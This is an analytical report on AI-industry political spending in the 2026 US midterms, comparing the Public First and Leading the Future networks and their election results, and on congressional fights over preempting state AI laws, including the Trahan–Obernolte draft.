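Most election advertising from AI-funded groups follows the Fairshake method and leaves AI out. The nonprofit has more reason to talk about AI because its job is to educate the public and build support for legislation, while a super PAC only needs its candidate to win. This division makes sense as a campaign tactic, but it means a win by a candidate the network supported often shows little about what voters think of AI.

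### What the Republican candidates have done on AI

A commenter on Transformer's article accused the network of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans. The accusation is too broad, but it fits some candidates better than others.

This explanation best fits Representative Kevin Hern of Oklahoma, who was running for the Senate. Defending Our Values spent about $808,000 on Hern in May, and Leading the Future's Republican committee added $221,000 in June. A candidate firmly opposed to preemption would have been an odd choice for Leading the Future. Hern was also the strong favorite, which suggests a different explanation, that both groups wanted a good relationship with a likely senator.

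Donalds also has support from both sides. In February, Leading the Future was putting $5 million into his campaign for governor of Florida. In July, Public First Action was advertising him as a conservative who supports AI safeguards.

Their votes are only weak evidence. Hern, Donalds and Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah all voted for the 2025 House budget bill that contained the moratorium, but the bill was mainly about taxes and spending, and nearly every House Republican voted for it. The senators in the network's advertisements, Blackburn, Ricketts, Hawley, Cotton and Moody, voted to remove the moratorium, but the vote was 99 to 1. Carlos De La Cruz of Texas, who received the most money of any Republican, about $1.5 million, was not in Congress and had no such votes.

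The candidates' legislative work is more informative. Hawley co-sponsored the AI liability bill that Carson endorsed, Blackburn wrote bills on children's safety and AI, and Maloy had been a go-between for Utah's legislators. But Maloy's primary opponent, Phil Lyman, campaigned harder against the technology companies. Lyman said that when Maloy defended data centers in a debate, she should have mentioned the super PAC's support: "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner."

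The network's stated reasons for its choices are narrower than "AI safety". Its July announcement said it would advertise for a dozen Republicans who had supported tighter control of semiconductors and other sensitive technology, and for members who had worked to keep preemption out of the annual defense bill. Both are real commitments, and the second directly concerns the issue that divides the networks. But a Republican can support chip controls because of China and still oppose requiring American companies to test their models. The network's Republican allies therefore agree with parts of its program, but often not with the parts about catastrophic risk.

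### Whether the network serves Anthropic's business

Lyman described the support for Maloy as part of an effort by Anthropic to shape the rules for its own industry. Critics on the other side of politics make a similar charge. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, White said the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, counts Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors that together gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. It says they all want to influence how the government regulates them.

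Anthropic denies that the policies are for its own benefit. In its February announcement, it argued that effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, to avoid holding back smaller companies. In July it went further, asking for the government to be able to fine AI companies, check their safety claims and, if necessary, slow or block the release of a dangerous model.

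Some of these policies would cost Anthropic money. If the government could block model releases, it could block Anthropic's, and the company would lose sales while it waited. Its main American competitors would face the same rules, however, and a company that already spends heavily on safety might find them easier to meet. That advantage would probably be small compared with the cost of a blocked model.

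Anthropic would benefit most clearly from its proposals on China. It wants stricter export controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Both measures would protect American security if Anthropic is right about the risks, and would also protect Anthropic from foreign competition. Chip controls are also one of the network's main reasons for choosing Republicans, so its outreach to Republicans is strongest on the issue where Anthropic has the clearest commercial interest.

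The donors are some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Employees of OpenAI and Google have little financial reason to help Anthropic, and Cohen told Transformer that the $500,000 gift was meant to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Donations from Anthropic employees are harder to interpret, because these donors may care about AI risk and also own shares in the company.

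Both motives could be present, and the network's policies would look much the same either way. The charge is a problem for its bipartisan strategy regardless, because Trump's advisers accused Anthropic of advancing a left-wing agenda. Lyman's attack on Maloy shows that a separate Republican committee does not remove the connection to Anthropic.

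## What the 2026 elections and the fight over a federal AI law showed

### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over the New York assemblyman Alex Bores. In November 2025, Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress in retaliation for his sponsorship of the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. It spent about $8 million against him. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to support him.

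In the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, Bores came a close second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on new data centers. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies", "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Published spending totals for the race differ, mainly because they count different groups. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts spending for Bores by all the pro-regulation super PACs at more than $18 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts it at $19 million. In the week of the primary, Politico put the Public First network's share at roughly $12 million. Molly White's tracker showed $13.2 million for the network by October, probably because it included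 later filings.

The $15 million that Stan (2026) attributed to Public First in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* is inconsistent with other reported figures. The October tracker shows the network spending about $16 million on all Democrats combined, and Axios reported that about $1.6 million had gone to Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. That leaves less than $15 million for Bores.

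Carson told Politico that the loss was "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money the AI safety movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a vocal champion of AI regulation.

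Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and its election-night statement did not mention Bores. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought the group might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher could be worse for the industry.

Carson is right that the threat to politicians weakened. Leading the Future wanted to show that writing an AI safety law could end a career, but the seat went to a co-sponsor of the same law. The group's position worsened in the fall, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation under pressure from technology workers, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*.

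But the race is poor evidence that support from Public First wins elections. Bores had more AI money behind him and lost, though Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attack had raised support for Bores, who was polling in single digits before it. That may be partly true, but more than $18 million in pro-Bores ads could also explain the rise.

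A Democratic primary in Manhattan also provides no evidence about Republicans. Utah provided better evidence on the same day, when Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won a race for the state Senate. Fiefia had refused to drop an AI transparency bill under pressure from the White House and had campaigned against AI super PAC money.

### The November results by party

In November the Public First network reportedly won 10 of the 17 congressional races it entered. Gage (2026) found in *The AI factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, that the network's Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost. The table lists the nine candidates Gage names, plus Bores. The party that won each seat in 2024 roughly indicates how safe the seat was.

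| Candidate | Party | Seat | Winner in 2024 | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York 12th | Democrat | Lost primary |
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado 8th | Republican | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7th | Republican | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7th | Republican | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California 11th | Democrat | Won |
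| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska (Senate) | Republican | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th | Democrat | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th | Democrat | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd | Democrat | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th | Democrat | Lost |

All four losing Republicans were trying to take seats that Democrats had won in 2024. Some of these seats were more favorable to Republicans than the table suggests. Texas, for example, had redrawn the 9th and 35th districts in 2025 to help Republicans. But it was a bad year for the party, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats.

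Gage's list leaves out Representatives Kevin Hern and Celeste Maloy, Republicans who sought seats in strongly Republican states. If both won, the network's Republicans won three of seven races instead of one of five. The total of 10 wins also implies that the candidates missing from the list won five races and lost three. So "mostly lost" fairly describes the network's Republicans in seats that Democrats could win, but probably not all its Republicans.

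Safe seats make any win rate hard to interpret. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency fund that both networks resemble, advertised a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

According to Gage, Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races it picked, where it backed the Republicans Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Its only win outside safe seats was with a Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican Public First had supported, in Florida's 25th district. In these races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI network paid for the ads.

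Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reported, and Carson said, "We showed our might." But the electoral wave that defeated Republicans backed by Leading the Future also defeated those backed by Public First, and it probably helped Rutinel, Poindexter and Brooks.

The networks looked for candidates who were likely to win or whose races were close, so a win does not show that the money caused it. In Nebraska, the network spent roughly $250,000 on February advertising for Ricketts, while Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. The effect of the $250,000 can't be isolated because there is no similar race without it to use as a comparison.

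### Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, had a perfect record in the general election by attacking candidates instead of supporting them. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC supported by AI company employees and teachers' unions, attacked politicians funded by the AI industry. Tomorrow Together's two leaders are openly Democratic, and one of them, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage places both groups among the "AI populists", who want to make the industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

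Gage counts 11 targets, five for Guardrails Alliance and six for Tomorrow Together, and reports that all of them lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. The Democratic wave could explain all nine Republican losses.

It cannot easily explain the tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. Leading the Future had supported Gomez, and Guardrails Alliance included the race in a $1.2 million campaign in October. The defeat suggests that industry money can hurt a candidate on the left, though voters may have had many other reasons to want someone new.

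These groups had an easier job than Public First, which had to persuade some of the same voters to support a Republican. Voters were angry at Republicans and at technology companies that year, so these groups could appeal to both kinds of anger in the same advertisement.

### Democratic advertisements and the Republican response

Democrats used the issue far more than Republicans did. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about "tech accountability" from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones between July and the end of October. Only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 had mentioned Big Tech.

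Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wanted this result, and its method may exaggerate the gap. Its staff searched for digital advertisements from candidates and prominent political committees. The two committees it names, End Citizens United and the League of Conservation Voters, mostly help Democrats. It also counted any advertisement with phrases like "data center", "big tech" or "surveillance", so a complaint about electricity bills would count if it mentioned data centers. Still, a gap of more than four to one is too large to dismiss.

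Opponents linked Senator Ricketts to Big Tech despite his support for chip controls. One of the advertisements attacked him for supporting tax giveaways to Meta.

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers together as either major or crucial to how they voted. Before the summer, Blue Rose Research had ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance, according to Rogelberg. The two results are not directly comparable, because the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together and did not make people choose between issues. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, so many people in the 56% may have been thinking about a data center near their home.

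Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, President Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety. Spicer (2026) urged them to write Trump's AI accord into law so that they could win the issue by 2028. This is partly good news for Carson and Stewart, because a prominent Republican was telling his party to compete on AI safety rather than oppose it. But Spicer treats AI safety as an issue for one party to win from the other, while Carson and Stewart say it belongs to neither.

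### The defeat of the moratorium

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies had their greatest success in Congress in 2025, against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. After the House passed the moratorium, senators tried to save it, first by tying it to federal broadband money and then with a five-year compromise that Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored. ARI publicized letters opposing the moratorium from 40 attorneys general and from 260 state lawmakers across all 50 states.

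Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Center for American Progress (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December, House Republican leaders dropped an attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited the defeat to a coalition ranging from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders.

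Both proposals would have overridden state laws without replacing them with a meaningful federal standard, so groups with very different goals could easily oppose them together.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined preemption of state laws with federal safety rules. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them in releasing it, according to Mollenkamp, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

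The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains the two sides of the trade. AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it;
- report serious safety incidents to the government within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger;
- hire a licensed outside auditor to check both the plan and the company's compliance.

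Breaking the transparency and reporting rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still regulate how people use or deploy AI, and their general laws would still apply to AI companies.

ARI opposed the draft because it thinks this line between development and deployment does not work. A developer trains a model, and a deployer offers it to the public, for example in an app. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argued that a deployer usually cannot fix a dangerous or biased model because it has no access to the training data or the model's internal parameters. On this view, a state that wants chatbots never to encourage self-harm has to regulate how companies train them. ARI made similar arguments about hiring discrimination, wages and copies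 of artists' voices. It put catastrophic risk last, an area in which the draft would override safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

ARI also wrote that it "would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework" just for being modest. It objected that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum.

Some of this is overstated. A deployer can filter a chatbot's answers without retraining the model, so a state law on deployment could prevent some of the harm. ARI also described the draft federal framework as having "no substantive requirements for model safety", although it includes audits, incident reports and fines. That description is defensible only in a narrow sense. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says the draft does not make clear what happens if an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

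Bullock, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, called the draft the best federal framework for AI safety so far but thought it would do more harm than good. The draft would override laws "specifically regulating" AI development, a phrase with no precedent in preemption law, and Bullock expected courts to apply it to more than the three state safety laws. This supports ARI's main objection, and Bullock has no need to please labor or child safety groups.

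### ARI's campaign against a bipartisan bill

ARI began advertising in Trahan's district three days before the draft came out. In the advertisements, ARI told constituents to call Trahan and sign a petition, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. ARI's partners included Public Citizen, Demand Progress and local chapters of Indivisible, all progressive groups. Carson said a Democrat advancing a freeze on state laws was just what the Trump administration and the big technology companies wanted.

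These partners and this message make sense in a Democratic district in Massachusetts, but a group that promotes bipartisanship was using Trump's name to discourage a Democrat from making a deal with Republicans. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) called the reaction a preview of what other liberal Democrats will face if they find common ground with Republicans on technology.

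ARI does not oppose every Republican idea. Carson had praised Blackburn's federal AI bill as "a rulebook that puts people first" in a statement published by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. The Trahan draft also had opponents well beyond the left, including AI industry groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The policy writer Anton Leicht had predicted this kind of difficulty months earlier in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. Child safety groups and unions, Leicht wrote, readily oppose a ten-year moratorium "because it preempts everyone's favorite idea", but they have much less reason to support a particular law about catastrophic risk. A union would rather have a law about jobs, and if a safety clause threatened that law's passage, the union would probably drop the clause. Safety advocates also cannot easily negotiate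 alone, because their partners would punish them if the talks failed.

Leicht therefore wanted safety advocates to accept broad preemption in return for strong but narrow rules on the most advanced models, and to do it before the midterms made AI more partisan. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht added that delay does little to advance safety advocates' goals, even though it blocks the industry's.

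The response to Trahan fits this account. Two weeks before the draft appeared, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked Trahan to "reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws", in a letter published by Tech Oversight (2026). No safety rules, however strong, could have satisfied that demand. ARI's stated position is more flexible, but in arguing against the draft it defended civil rights, workers, children and artists before it turned to catastrophic risk, as one would expect from a group that has to keep such a coalition together.

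Bullock thinks a deal is possible if federal safety rules replace only the state laws on the same subject. Bullock expects that most AI safety advocates and some other opponents, such as child safety groups, would then support the bill or stay neutral. But Leicht argued that the industry's side would want preemption to cover more than catastrophic risk, since preemption is what it would gain from the deal. A narrow bill would therefore be the most likely to keep ARI's coalition together, but would offer the least to the Republicans whose votes it needs.
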